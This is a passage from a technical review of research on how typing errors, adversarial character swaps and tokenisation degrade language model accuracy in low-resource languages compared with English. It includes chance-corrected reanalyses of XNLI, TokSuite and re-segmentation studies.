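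Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not protect against typing errors. The tuned models often lost as many points as the base models, and sometimes more. On MGSM, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning relies on clean prompts and so prepares models poorly for real input. But the tuned models started higher, so an equal absolute drop is a smaller relative one. The results are therefore stronger evidence that tuning fails to solve the problem than that it makes models more fragile.

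The Bengali experiment by Sijan and colleagues shows a similar pattern when models are trained with definitions of the event types. The definitions raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on clean text from 55.2 to 60.6, but they also increased its loss from spelling errors from 4.6 to 6.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they raised the clean score by 2.3 points and cut the loss from 5.4 to 3.0 points.

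Zhao and colleagues also compared prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples. Gemma and Qwen scored higher with up to three, but the gap between their scores on clean and noisy text stayed about the same. OLMo gained nothing and sometimes did worse. The examples contained typing errors along with correct answers, so a few demonstrations are apparently not enough to teach a model to read such text better.

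### Yorùbá questions

Yorùbá, a West African language with over 40 million speakers, is low-resource but uses the Latin alphabet, a combination missing from MulTypo. Its accents mark tone and can change a word's meaning: *Ògún* is a god, *ogun* means war and *ogún* means twenty. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) tested three commercial models on 50 questions about Yorùbá culture and general knowledge.

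They inserted, replaced or swapped characters, or used a random mixture of errors that included symbols such as "3" for "e". They applied each of the four kinds of error to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the characters, with three random versions at each level. This gave 48 noisy versions of each question and 2,400 in all. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three models, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for comprehension, accuracy and fluency, with the clean question for reference. It also noted whether the model had declined to answer or asked for clarification.

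The table gives the comprehension score, followed by the share of questions that the model did not answer.

| Characters altered | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 (0.4%) | 4.9 (0.7%) | 4.9 (1.0%) |
| 20% | 4.2 (2.5%) | 4.3 (8.4%) | 4.5 (8.0%) |
| 30% | 3.1 (13.4%) | 3.2 (29.4%) | 3.4 (19.7%) |
| 40% | 2.2 (38.1%) | 2.3 (59.1%) | 2.1 (35.0%) |

Replacing characters did the most harm and inserting them did the least. Okewunmi and colleagues also tested Gemini on English translations of the questions, adding errors in the same way. Its scores for comprehension and accuracy stayed high in English but fell steeply in Yorùbá. Okewunmi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater amount of English in the training data, including English with mistakes. The experiment does not test that explanation, and the loss of accents puts Yorùbá at a disadvantage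 that English does not have.

The noise levels are also much higher than they appear next to MulTypo's, because an error in 10% of characters affects about a third of four-letter words, and an error in 40% affects almost nine in ten. Even a human reader might ask what such a noisy question meant, so a request for clarification is not always a failure. The study is good evidence that performance degrades sooner in Yorùbá than in English under extreme noise. But the lowest level, which already exceeds what most people would type by accident, did little damage, with all three models still scoring 4.8 or more.

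The scores are somewhat uncertain because Gemini graded its own answers as well as its competitors', and it may miss some poor answers in Yorùbá. The 2,400 versions also come from only 50 questions, so they are much less varied than 2,400 separate questions would be.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Yorùbá study are now several generations old. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested how the strongest models that companies offer handle typing errors in a low-resource language, so the size of the gap between languages is unknown for these models.

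Tests of recent large models mostly use English. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing lower even the largest models' scores on multiple-choice questions by several points. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost the most despite scoring high on clean text. The study counts the worst result within each group of changes, so the typical loss is smaller. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but Korean has much more text available than Yorùbá.

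The closest evidence on low-resource languages comes from a test of changes other than typing errors. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems new numbers, added an irrelevant sentence to each, and tested five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The median drop was 13.5 points in Twi, 13.1 in Igbo and 11.4 in Yorùbá, against 8.8 in English and 4.7 in Chinese. Swahili, also low-resource, lost only 7.5. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the most robust of the five, still lost 8.7 points in Twi and 4.8 in English. These changes alter the problem itself rather than its spelling, so the results may not carry over to typing errors.

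*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) asked models to sort 3,153 real WhatsApp messages from India about pregnancy and newborn babies by urgency. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, and over 80% of those in Hindi used Latin letters instead of the Hindi script. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about as well in the native scripts as in English. With Latin spelling, they scored 1 to 8 points lower on average, and the gap for Nepali reached 24 points in some models. People choose Latin spelling deliberately, so it isn't a typo, but it also gives the model unfamiliar forms of familiar words.

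In languages with very little text, a model may not know the standard forms at all. *DATASHI* (2026) tested several models on converting informal spelling into standard spelling in Tashlhiyt, a Berber language of Morocco. Without examples, the word error rate, roughly the share of words a model gets wrong, was 37.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51.9% for GPT-5. Examples lowered each rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A model can sometimes understand a word it cannot spell, but with error rates this high it would probably struggle to tell a typing error from an unfamiliar word.

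## Experiments that do not fit the pattern

In some experiments, English is among the least robust languages. On the XNLI inference test, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that English lost more points than any other language in eight of nine models and tied with German in the ninth. Several older studies also contain results that conflict with the general pattern. Correcting for random guessing and unequal amounts of noise removes some of these conflicts, but not all.

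### English and Hindi on the same test

The nine models range from 179 million to 13 billion parameters, and all are older than the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models in the MulTypo experiments. The two smallest, mBERT and XLM-R, learned by filling in missing words. Five are different sizes of Google's mT5, and the other two are BLOOM and Falcon, with 7 billion parameters each. The researchers trained each model on clean XNLI examples from all the test languages combined. They then added errors from WikiTypo, their dictionary of Wikipedia corrections, to the test items.

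XLM-R lost 9.58 points of accuracy in English (from 84.79% to 75.21%) but only 3.49 in Hindi (from 74.35% to 70.86%). The difference was much smaller in the largest model, mT5-13B, which lost 5.25 points in English and 5.11 in Hindi.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues give two reasons for the large English losses. The English text had more errors (14 per 100 words, against 9 in Hindi), and a larger share of them were in nouns and verbs, which usually carry more of a sentence's meaning than adjectives and adverbs. By their counts, nouns and verbs made up 45% of the altered words in English, 35% in French, 34% in Spanish and 26% in German.

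The second reason does not explain the German results well. German had by far the smallest share of altered nouns and verbs, yet it lost more points than French in six of the eight models that cover both languages. This may be because German received slightly more errors than French. The software that identified nouns and verbs did not cover Hindi or Turkish, so the second reason remains untested for the comparison between English and Hindi.

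Some of the English loss may also come from errors that alter the question. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues added errors from a similar dictionary to XNLI, their language experts found that more noise sometimes changed the correct answer. Partly for this reason, Cooper Stickland and colleagues set the noise rate for XNLI at 5%, whereas Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues aimed for 20%. If noise changes the correct answer more often in English than in Hindi, models will seem less robust in English than they are.

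### Floor effects

A model that guesses at random shows almost no absolute drop when typing errors are added, because it has no accuracy above chance to lose. In a milder version of this, called a floor effect, the score drops only a little because it was already low on clean text. In an extreme case from research on controlling the sentiment of a model's output, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a success rate of 1.8% for a Qwen3 model in Hausa, a West African language. Noise could lower that score by at most 1.8 points.

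Floor effects also distort comparisons between less extreme scores. Suppose that noise removes the same share, k, of a model's margin above guessing in every language, and that guessing earns a score of g. Then:

absolute drop = k × (clean score − g)

relative drop = k × (1 − g ÷ clean score)

chance-corrected drop = k

The first two drops grow with the clean score, even though noise removes the same fraction of the margin in every case. The table shows this for a test with four answer options, where g is 25% and noise removes a fifth of the margin.

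| | High-resource language | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 85% | 40% |
| Noisy score | 73% | 37% |
| Absolute drop | 12 points | 3 points |
| Relative drop | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| Chance-corrected drop | 20% | 20% |

On multiple-choice tests, absolute and relative drops therefore tend to make high-resource languages look more fragile. On tasks where guessing would score zero, such as translation or open-ended mathematics, the relative and chance-corrected drops are the same.

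The three measures can each rank the same two languages differently. In the XNLI results of Cooper Stickland and colleagues, mBERT's score fell from 82.0% to 77.9% in English and from 62.2% to 59.1% in Turkish. English lost more points (4.1 against 3.1), both languages had a relative drop of 5.0%, and Turkish had the larger chance-corrected drop (10.7% against 8.4%).

The same correction for guessing reverses the order of Bengali and German for OLMo in the MulTypo experiments of Zhao and colleagues, where its relative drop was slightly smaller in Bengali. If every task has equal weight, guessing would earn an average of about 12.5 points on the Bengali tasks and 16.7 on the German and English ones. After the correction, the drop is about 15% in Bengali, 11% in German and 4% in English. The Bengali figure is rough because the clean score is less than 8 points above guessing, so a small change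 in either score would alter it considerably.

Chance correction has other limits. It treats all the questions a model can answer as equally easy to disrupt, but a weak model may be able to answer only the simplest ones, and typos may disrupt those least. It also does not help when the languages received different amounts of noise.

### The English and Hindi results recalculated

The figures below, corrected for guessing, are calculated from the published scores and are not reported by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. Guessing earns 33.3% on XNLI. XLM-R's clean English score was 51.5 points above that, and it lost 9.58 points, or 18.6% of that margin. In Hindi it lost 3.49 of 41.0 points, or 8.5%, so the loss is still larger in English. For mT5-13B the order reverses, with a loss of 9.1% in English and 10.0% in Hindi.

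The second correction adjusts for unequal amounts of noise. It divides each chance-corrected drop by the share of words altered, then scales the result to 10 errors per 100 words. This assumes that the drop grows in proportion to the number of errors. The table covers the eight models tested in both languages. Each cell lists English first, then Hindi.

| Model | Absolute drop (points) | Chance-corrected drop | Chance-corrected drop per 10 errors in 100 words |
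|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 10.6 / 3.0 | 21.6% / 8.1% | 15.4% / 8.8% |
| XLM-R | 9.6 / 3.5 | 18.6% / 8.5% | 13.3% / 9.2% |
| mT5-300M | 8.1 / 1.9 | 19.9% / 6.3% | 14.2% / 6.8% |
| mT5-580M | 10.2 / 5.1 | 20.0% / 12.4% | 14.3% / 13.4% |
| mT5-1B | 8.4 / 5.1 | 15.2% / 11.1% | 10.9% / 12.1% |
| mT5-3B | 7.0 / 4.2 | 12.3% / 8.6% | 8.8% / 9.3% |
| BLOOM-7B | 7.1 / 4.5 | 12.6% / 10.0% | 9.0% / 10.9% |
| mT5-13B | 5.3 / 5.1 | 9.1% / 10.0% | 6.5% / 10.9% |

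With both corrections, Hindi loses more than English in the four larger models and less in the four smaller ones. Only the result for mT5-13B is clear. The two languages are close in mT5-1B, mT5-3B and BLOOM. If the second correction uses errors per test item instead of per word, English again loses slightly more in mT5-1B and mT5-3B, but not in BLOOM.

The assumption of proportional losses is plausible for XNLI but unproven. Zhao and colleagues tested a small Gemma model, and its XNLI score fell by 6.5 points as the typo rate rose from 10% to 40%, and by another 6.1 points from 40% to 70%. This decline is nearly linear, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the first few errors. If those do the most harm, the correction exaggerates the losses in Hindi, which received fewer errors.

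A better solution is to compare only English and Hindi items in WikiTypo that contain equal numbers of errors. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of whether models depend on their written reasoning, had a similar problem. The program that inserted mistakes into the reasoning was supposed to change one word each time, but it did so in 67% of English cases and only about half of Bengali and Swahili cases. The researchers repeated the analysis using only single-word changes and still found a difference between high-resource and low-resource languages.

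After the corrections, the largest model broadly follows the general pattern. For every 10 errors per 100 words, mT5-13B loses 6.5% of its margin in English, 6.4% in German, 6.3% in French and 7.0% in Spanish. It loses more in Hindi (10.9%), which has much less training text than the other four languages.

Turkish remains an exception, as mT5-13B loses only 4.2% on it. mT5 had 71 billion tokens of Turkish text available for training, compared with 347 billion of German and 2,733 billion of English. Yet all seven models that cover both Turkish and English lose less on Turkish, with or without the corrections. Turkish words are long, so one wrong letter may leave more of the word intact, but the experiment does not test this.

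Training data share alone does not explain the results for mBERT and mT5. English made up 10.8% of mBERT's training text and Hindi 0.26%, a ratio of about 40 to 1. In mT5 the ratio was only about 5 to 1, because its developers gave low-resource languages extra weight. If data share determined robustness, Hindi would be less robust relative to English in mBERT than in mT5, but the opposite is true for four of the five mT5 models, all except the smallest.

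### Other tasks in the same study

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also used WikiTypo errors on SNIPS, a set of short spoken commands that models sort into seven types. Scores fell most in Hindi for four of the five mT5 models, even though Hindi received the fewest errors per word. But the drops were small. In mT5-1B, the score fell 1.43 points in Hindi and 0.50 in English, or about 20 and 7 commands out of 1,400. The models scored between 97% and 99% on most of the clean sets, which suggests that the commands are too easy to reveal much about robustness.

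In a third test, models had to find names in short texts containing simulated keyboard errors. mT5-13B lost more points in English than in German (2.63 against 1.59), but its score on clean text was much higher in English (52.6 against 32.4). The relative drops were almost identical, at 5.0% and 4.9%. The test did not include noisy Hindi text, so it cannot show how Hindi compares with English.

### Earlier results for XLM-R and mBERT

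Cooper Stickland and colleagues had already reported larger drops in high-resource languages in several of their tests. They trained XLM-R and mBERT on task examples in English only, then tested them in other languages. On XNLI, with noise intended to alter 5% of words, XLM-R lost 3.9 points in English, 3.8 in German and 2.3 in Turkish. In Hindi, XLM-R's score rose slightly, from 69.7% to 70.3%, and mBERT's rose from 60.5% to 61.5%.

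They suggested that scores in low-resource languages were already too low to fall much, and that the noise in those languages was less varied because the dictionaries were smaller. They also said models might adapt too closely to clean text in high-resource languages, but left this for later research.

A floor effect cannot explain the XNLI result for Hindi, because XLM-R's clean score was 36 points above guessing and had room to fall. Dictionary size is not a good explanation either. The English dictionary had 130,000 error pairs and the Turkish one 250,000, but the English score fell more. The Hindi dictionary had only 40,000, and perhaps many of its errors affected words that did not matter for the answer. The gains are small, so they could also be due to chance.

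Low starting scores better explain the apparent exception in a task where models find details such as cities and dates in requests for flight information. XLM-R lost 7.1 points in German and 4.7 in Hindi, but it started from 74.4 in German and only 42.9 in Hindi, so the relative drop was larger in Hindi (11.0% against 9.5%). The noise rate was also lower in Hindi, at 5% of words compared with 20% in German, although the true gap was probably smaller because the program aimed to put at least one error in every sentence. The result therefore supports the general pattern once starting scores and noise rates are taken into account.

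No correction is necessary on another task, sorting commands by intent, where XLM-R lost 0.4 points in English and 3.5 in Hindi. However, English had an advantage throughout these experiments because the models had been trained on the tasks only in English.

### Deliberate attacks in Indian languages

Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, tested four small models in 12 Indian languages. They used an adversarial attack, which searches for changes that make the model fail, rather than random errors. The program first hid each word in turn to find which words most influenced the answer. Starting with the most influential, it then replaced a letter with one that sounds or looks similar, such as घ (gha) and ध (dha) in Hindi, looking for a version that changed the answer.

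The table shows results for IndicBERTv2, a model built for Indian languages, which had to decide whether reviews were positive or negative.

| Language | Clean accuracy | After similar-sounding changes | After similar-looking changes | Average word length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 85.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% | 5.8 |
| Bengali | 95.5% | 25.6% | 43.7% | 5.2 |
| Hindi | 95.7% | 29.0% | 34.3% | 4.2 |
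| Marathi | 94.7% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 5.6 |
| Malayalam | 93.9% | 34.8% | 59.5% | 8.7 |

Bodo, a Sino-Tibetan language with little training text, did worst, as the general pattern predicts. But Hindi did worse than Marathi on all three tasks and with both kinds of change, although Hindi has more training text and the two share a script. Correcting for chance does not help here, because the attack selects failures and pushes accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing.

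Ghosh and colleagues suggest that Dravidian languages such as Malayalam do well because their words are long, so changing one letter does less damage. The same argument could explain why Hindi does worse than Marathi, which has longer words. But Hindi also seemed the most vulnerable, and Dravidian languages were again the most robust, when the researchers replaced whole words with synonyms, a test in which word length should matter much less. The number of synonyms each language has may have affected that result, so the difference between Hindi and Marathi still lacks a good explanation.

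The attack also made some texts harder for people. In a small test with native speakers, accuracy on Bengali reviews fell from 94% to 80% after similar-looking changes, and from 91% to 82% after similar-sounding ones. Some of the changes therefore went beyond noise that readers can easily ignore. The results show how badly a model can fail in the worst case, which may differ from how much accuracy it loses on average from accidental typos.

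### Replaced names and words

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) paired related languages, one with more data than the other. The pairs covered 21 languages, but they tested only the 13 with less data, including Welsh, Breton, Sicilian and Hindi. For each of these, they compared a model trained on that language with one trained on its higher-resource partner, such as English, French or Arabic. They altered the text by replacing names and surrounding words, not individual letters.

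On the task of finding names, models trained on the partner language seemed more robust than those trained on the test language. When the researchers changed both names and surrounding words, mBERT lost an average of 4.4 points after training on the partner language and 16.7 after training on the test language. The models trained on the partner language started from lower scores, averaging about 75 compared with 93, but this explains little of the gap, because the relative drops are still about 6% and 18%.

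A more likely explanation for the Hindi-trained model's 20-point loss is that the program had far more words to replace. It replaced words that also appeared in the training text, and a model's training text shares more words with a test in the same language. With Arabic training and a Hindi test, the overlap was under 5% for names, and mBERT's score did not change.

A second task, choosing the right title for a section of a Wikipedia article from four options, may show a floor effect. XLM-R, which had no Sicilian in its original training text, scored 40.0% in Sicilian and lost only 1.0 point to noise. In Catalan it scored 83.9% and lost 5.9 points. As a share of the score above chance (25%), the drops are much closer, at about 7% and 10%. The Sicilian test set was also so small that one point represents only about three questions.

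These results cannot show whether high-resource languages are more robust, because the study tested none of the high-resource partners. They also provide little evidence about typing errors, because a reader can recover a misspelt name from its remaining letters but not a name that has been replaced by another.

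## How tokenisation turns a small error into a large one

A one-character typing error can change every token a model receives for a word. The tokeniser matches strings against its vocabulary without first correcting their spelling. A misspelt word is usually not in that vocabulary, so the tokeniser builds it from other pieces.

### From one keystroke to new tokens

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a close variant. To build a BPE vocabulary, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. To process new text, the tokeniser normally splits it at the spaces, then applies the same merges in the same order within each piece.

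A single typo can block these merges. Llama 3.2's tokeniser keeps "doctor" whole but cuts "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model learned the values for those three tokens mostly from other words, so it has to infer from their order and the surrounding text that they mean "doctor".

A misplaced space can do even more damage, as Altıntaş and colleagues show with the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days). Someone who presses the space bar one letter late types "güns ayısı". The tokeniser processes "güns" and "ayısı" separately, so no merge can rejoin the "s" to "ayısı" and restore the word.

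| Tokeniser | gün sayısı | güns ayısı |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | gün, sayısı | gü, ns, ay, ısı |
| mBERT | gün, sayısı | gün, s, ay, ısı |
| ByT5 | 13 single bytes | the same 13 bytes, with two swapped |

With Llama 3.2's tokeniser, the error replaces both original tokens. One of the new tokens, "ay", is the Turkish word for "month", although the question is about days. ByT5 is a byte-level model, which reads single bytes and has no learned vocabulary of word pieces, so the error in its input is no larger than the original typo.

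Errors also make the input longer. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added MulTypo's errors to English film reviews and inference questions. At a typo rate of 40%, the input to BERT, an older English model, grew by 29.8% for the reviews and 29.1% for the questions.

*SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens survive a small change to a word in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. The study altered 10,000 words in each language with typos or different endings, then divided the number of tokens the two versions of a word share by the number of distinct tokens across both. By this measure, mBERT's two versions of "gün sayısı" score 0.20, because they share one of five distinct tokens. A BPE tokeniser averaged 0.39 in Hindi, 0.31 in Marathi and 0.32 in Gujarati. The study has no English figures, so it cannot show whether these languages fare worse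 than English.

Some errors do harm without splitting a word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models got it wrong, although both words are single tokens. An error can also produce more meaningful pieces than the correct spelling does. The tokenisers of Gemma 2 and BLOOM split the correct Turkish word "saatteki" (in the hour) into "sa", "atte" and "ki", which mean little, but split the misspelling "saatdeki" into "saat" (hour), "de" (in) and the suffix "ki". Yet the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser had the largest relative drop of the 14 on Turkish grammatical errors, at 29%. Meaningful pieces apparently help little if the model has learned the word from different ones.

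### Why other languages start with more fragments

Because BPE selects tokens by frequency, a vocabulary built mostly from English text may keep a rare English word whole and split an everyday Turkish one.

The structure of a language also matters. A Turkish noun can take a long series of endings, and each resulting form is rarer than the noun itself, so Turkish would probably have fewer whole-word tokens than English even if the two had equal amounts of text. In Hindi, a tokeniser may separate a vowel sign from its consonant or cut a word in a misleading place. Rathore and colleagues give the example of "asādhāran" (extraordinary), which consists of the prefix "a" and "sādhāran" (ordinary). BPE cuts it into "asā" and "dhāran", neither of which is the word for "ordinary".

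Altıntaş and colleagues measured fragmentation on translations of the same sentences. TokenMonster, a tokeniser built only from English text, needs 1.75 tokens per word in English, 4.31 in Turkish and 7.74 in Farsi. XGLM's tokeniser, built from many languages, needs 1.23 in English, 1.69 in Turkish and 1.36 in Farsi. If fragmentation were the main reason that noise does more harm outside English, a model using TokenMonster should be much more fragile in Farsi and Turkish than one using XGLM's tokeniser.

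### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Existing models differ in size, design and training text as well as tokeniser, so comparing them cannot isolate the tokeniser's effect. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models from scratch, each with a different tokeniser but the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens: 40 billion of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

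The models then answered multiple-choice questions in their original form and with changes made by native speakers. The noise category includes keyboard slips, letters misread by a scanner, missing letters and misplaced spaces. On average, noise caused a relative drop of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. The table gives the results for eight of the tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | Tokens per word: English | Turkish | Farsi | Relative drop from noise: English | Other languages |
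|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 1.75 | 4.31 | 7.74 | 10% | 18% |
| ByT5 | 4.40 | 6.49 | 7.72 | 14% | 18% |
| BLOOM | 1.31 | 2.71 | 2.01 | 18% | 18% |
| XGLM | 1.23 | 1.69 | 1.36 | 12% | 22% |
| mBERT | 1.15 | 1.99 | 1.53 | 18% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.26 | 2.38 | 1.94 | 15% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 | 1.14 | 2.23 | 1.83 | 16% | 25% |
| Aya | 1.19 | 2.17 | 1.85 | 19% | 25% |

Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between tokens per word and robustness, contrary to the prediction that splitting words into more tokens makes models less robust. TokenMonster and ByT5 cut Farsi into almost eight tokens per word, yet models using them lose less performance outside English than models using the XGLM, Gemma 2 or Aya tokenisers.

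Tokenisation alone does not explain the gap between English and the other languages. The models also saw far more English, and the difference is larger in words than in tokens. At Llama 3.2's tokens-per-word rates, 40 billion English tokens are about 32 billion words, while 15 billion Turkish tokens are only about 6 billion.

ByT5's tokeniser has no word pieces for an error to break up. The model that uses it still loses 4 percentage points more in other languages than in English, so part of the gap must have another cause. The average gap is 6 points, but the test has only 40 basic questions per language, too few to show how much of the difference is due to tokenisation. The model with BLOOM's tokeniser has no gap, because it loses slightly less than average in the other languages and slightly more than average in English.

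Different scores on clean text don't explain the gap between English and the other languages. The models averaged about 95% on the original English questions and 82% in the other languages, and random guessing would score 25%. Based on these averages, the drop after correcting for chance is about 20% in English and 30% in the other languages, so the correction widens the gap.

The mix of errors has some influence, however. The figure for the other languages includes Chinese typed in Latin letters without spaces, which caused a 53% drop. Keyboard slips allow a fairer comparison because the researchers tested them in all five languages. The drop was 18% in English and Italian, 19% in Chinese, 24% in Turkish and 26% in Farsi. Italian matched English even though the models had seen much less of it.

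English lost more in two other categories. Spelling and grammatical errors caused an average drop of 11% in English and 8% in the other languages, but Turkish and Italian differed widely. Turkish lost more than English on both spelling (22% against 14%) and grammar (13% against 4%), while Italian lost 9% on spelling and nothing on grammar. Changes in word form caused a drop of 24% in English and 4% elsewhere, mainly because of contractions such as "Google's" for "Google is", which have no counterpart in the Turkish questions. On inflections, which the researchers tested in both languages, English still lost more than Turkish (12% against 7%).

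Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokeniser matters more for robustness than model size does. This holds for their average over all types of change, but less well for noise. They trained models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokeniser. In English, the drop from noise was 20% for the smallest model (300 million parameters) and 9% for the largest (7 billion). In the other languages, it fell from 26% to 14%.

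TokSuite also tested models released by companies. Google's Gemma-2-2B has the same tokeniser as one of the TokSuite models but was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Noise reduced its performance by 2% in English and 20% in the other languages, compared with 16% and 25% for the TokSuite model. The shared tokeniser cannot explain why the loss almost disappeared in English but not in the other languages. The make-up of the training text is a more likely reason, though the two models also differ in design.

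### Changing the segmentation without changing the text

A typing error changes both the spelling of a word and its tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) studies the second effect alone by splitting unchanged text into different tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a text in one way, called its canonical tokenisation, but the vocabulary allows many others. For example, "time" is usually one token, but it can also be split into "ti" and "me" or into four single letters. A four-letter word can be cut in three places, so it has up to 2³ = 8 segmentations.

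The researchers tested three models on six benchmarks in 27 languages. They gave each model the text in its normal segmentation, in one chosen at random from all valid segmentations, and split into single characters. The figures are averages over languages and benchmarks.

| Model | Score with normal segmentation | Relative drop, random segmentation | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
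| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Segmentation matters even when every letter is correct. But these figures do not predict the loss from typing errors, because much more of the text was changed. Ghosh and Jyothi re-segmented the instruction, question and answer options, whereas a typo rate of 10% affects at most one word in ten. Random segmentation also favours short pieces, since there are many more ways to cut a word into several parts than to leave it almost whole.

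Even in English, the effect depends heavily on the model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, randomly re-tokenised an easy set of English science questions. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 2.2 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.6 and OLMo-2-7B lost 37.0. But in the MulTypo experiments, OLMo lost a smaller share of its English score than Qwen at a typo rate of 10%. The tests used different tasks and versions of Qwen, but the reversal suggests that sensitivity to segmentation is a poor predictor of how well a model handles moderate noise.

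### Fragmentation and sequence length

Ghosh and Jyothi report that more fragmented languages are more sensitive to re-segmentation. Their statistical test, however, compares questions within a single language. For each question in a multilingual science benchmark, they predicted whether the model would answer correctly after re-segmentation. The predictors were whether it had answered correctly with the normal segmentation and the number of tokens per word in the question. In simplified form:

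log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (correct before) + c × (tokens per word)

A negative value of c means models are more likely to fail on heavily fragmented questions after re-segmentation. In the four languages the paper reports, c was −1.11 for English, −0.97 for Chinese, −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque. In English, an extra 0.1 tokens per word lowers the odds of a correct answer by about 10%.

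This is weak evidence about differences between languages. The effect is smallest in Basque, which has little training text and should be one of the languages where fragmentation matters most. Fragmented questions also tend to contain rare words and names, which may make them harder in other ways. Controlling for whether the model got the question right the first time only partly accounts for that.

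Re-segmentation also usually increases the number of tokens, and longer input might be harder to process wherever the cuts fall. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the normal one. The drops below are calculated from their scores and corrected for chance, assuming that guessing scores 25%.

| Language | Normal segmentation | Different segmentation, similar length | Chance-corrected drop |
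|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | 0.2% |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 | −0.7% |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | 9.9% |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 | 10.5% |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | 14.5% |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 | 21.8% |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the loss largely persists when length is controlled. This is true of Basque and Hungarian, but the loss disappears in English and French. This contrast is the study's best evidence for a difference between languages, and these mild changes are also closer to what a few typing errors would cause. However, the Basque questions may have changed more than the English ones, because a program can move more token boundaries without lengthening the text in a language with many short tokens.

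The opposite pattern appeared in a separate test, which used each model's internal representation of a sentence to find its translation among sentences in another language. High-resource European languages had the best results with normal segmentation but generally lost the most accuracy when the segmentation changed, although Thai was the most sensitive single language. Yorùbá did badly with every segmentation. The difference in losses is probably partly a floor effect, since the European languages had much more accuracy to lose.

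### Why fragmentation gives conflicting results

Fragmentation is associated with greater sensitivity in Ghosh and Jyothi's study but does not explain the differences between tokenisers in TokSuite. One reason is that each TokSuite model was trained with its own tokeniser, so the TokenMonster model was trained on billions of tokens of Farsi text split into small pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi instead gave finished models segmentations that were rare or absent in their training.

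The two studies also measure different things. Tokens per word describes clean text, but the effect of a typing error depends on how many of those tokens it changes. One wrong letter in a single-token word replaces everything the model normally receives for that word, whereas the same error in a word split into six tokens may leave four or five unchanged. Altıntaş and colleagues likewise observed that tokenisers that keep words whole tended to be more vulnerable to noise. Rathore and colleagues also tested MorphTok, which cuts Hindi into about twice as many tokens as BPE does. After a small change to a word, token overlap was 0.80 with MorphTok and 0.39 with BPE.

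The nine languages that Ghosh and Jyothi left out of their main analysis fit this explanation. They excluded these languages, which include Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters. A typical Bengali sentence has only a few thousand valid segmentations with Qwen's tokeniser and about 10⁶⁴ with Gemma's. In a separate test on these languages, random segmentation lowered Qwen's score in Bengali from 57.7 to 52.6 and Gemma's from 65.6 to 53.8. Gemma's score probably fell further because its tokeniser normally keeps longer pieces of text intact, and random segmentation breaks them up.

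Bengali is a difficult case for the idea that re-segmentation makes low-resource languages fragile. In the MulTypo experiments, Qwen3's relative drop in performance at a typo rate of 10% was largest in Bengali. But a typo can hardly break up a Bengali word further when the tokeniser has already cut it into characters, so re-segmentation is unlikely to be the main cause of that drop. Fragmentation could still contribute by making Bengali harder to learn, and the small amount of Bengali in the training text could also play a part.

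### Models that read bytes or images

If a fixed vocabulary makes small errors larger, one remedy is to do without it. TokSuite's results for ByT5 support this to some extent. The model with ByT5's tokeniser was among the three whose performance dropped least under noise in languages other than English, although it was trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 452 for the model with Llama 3.2's tokeniser. The disadvantage is that the model has to process 4.4 units for an average English word instead of 1.26.

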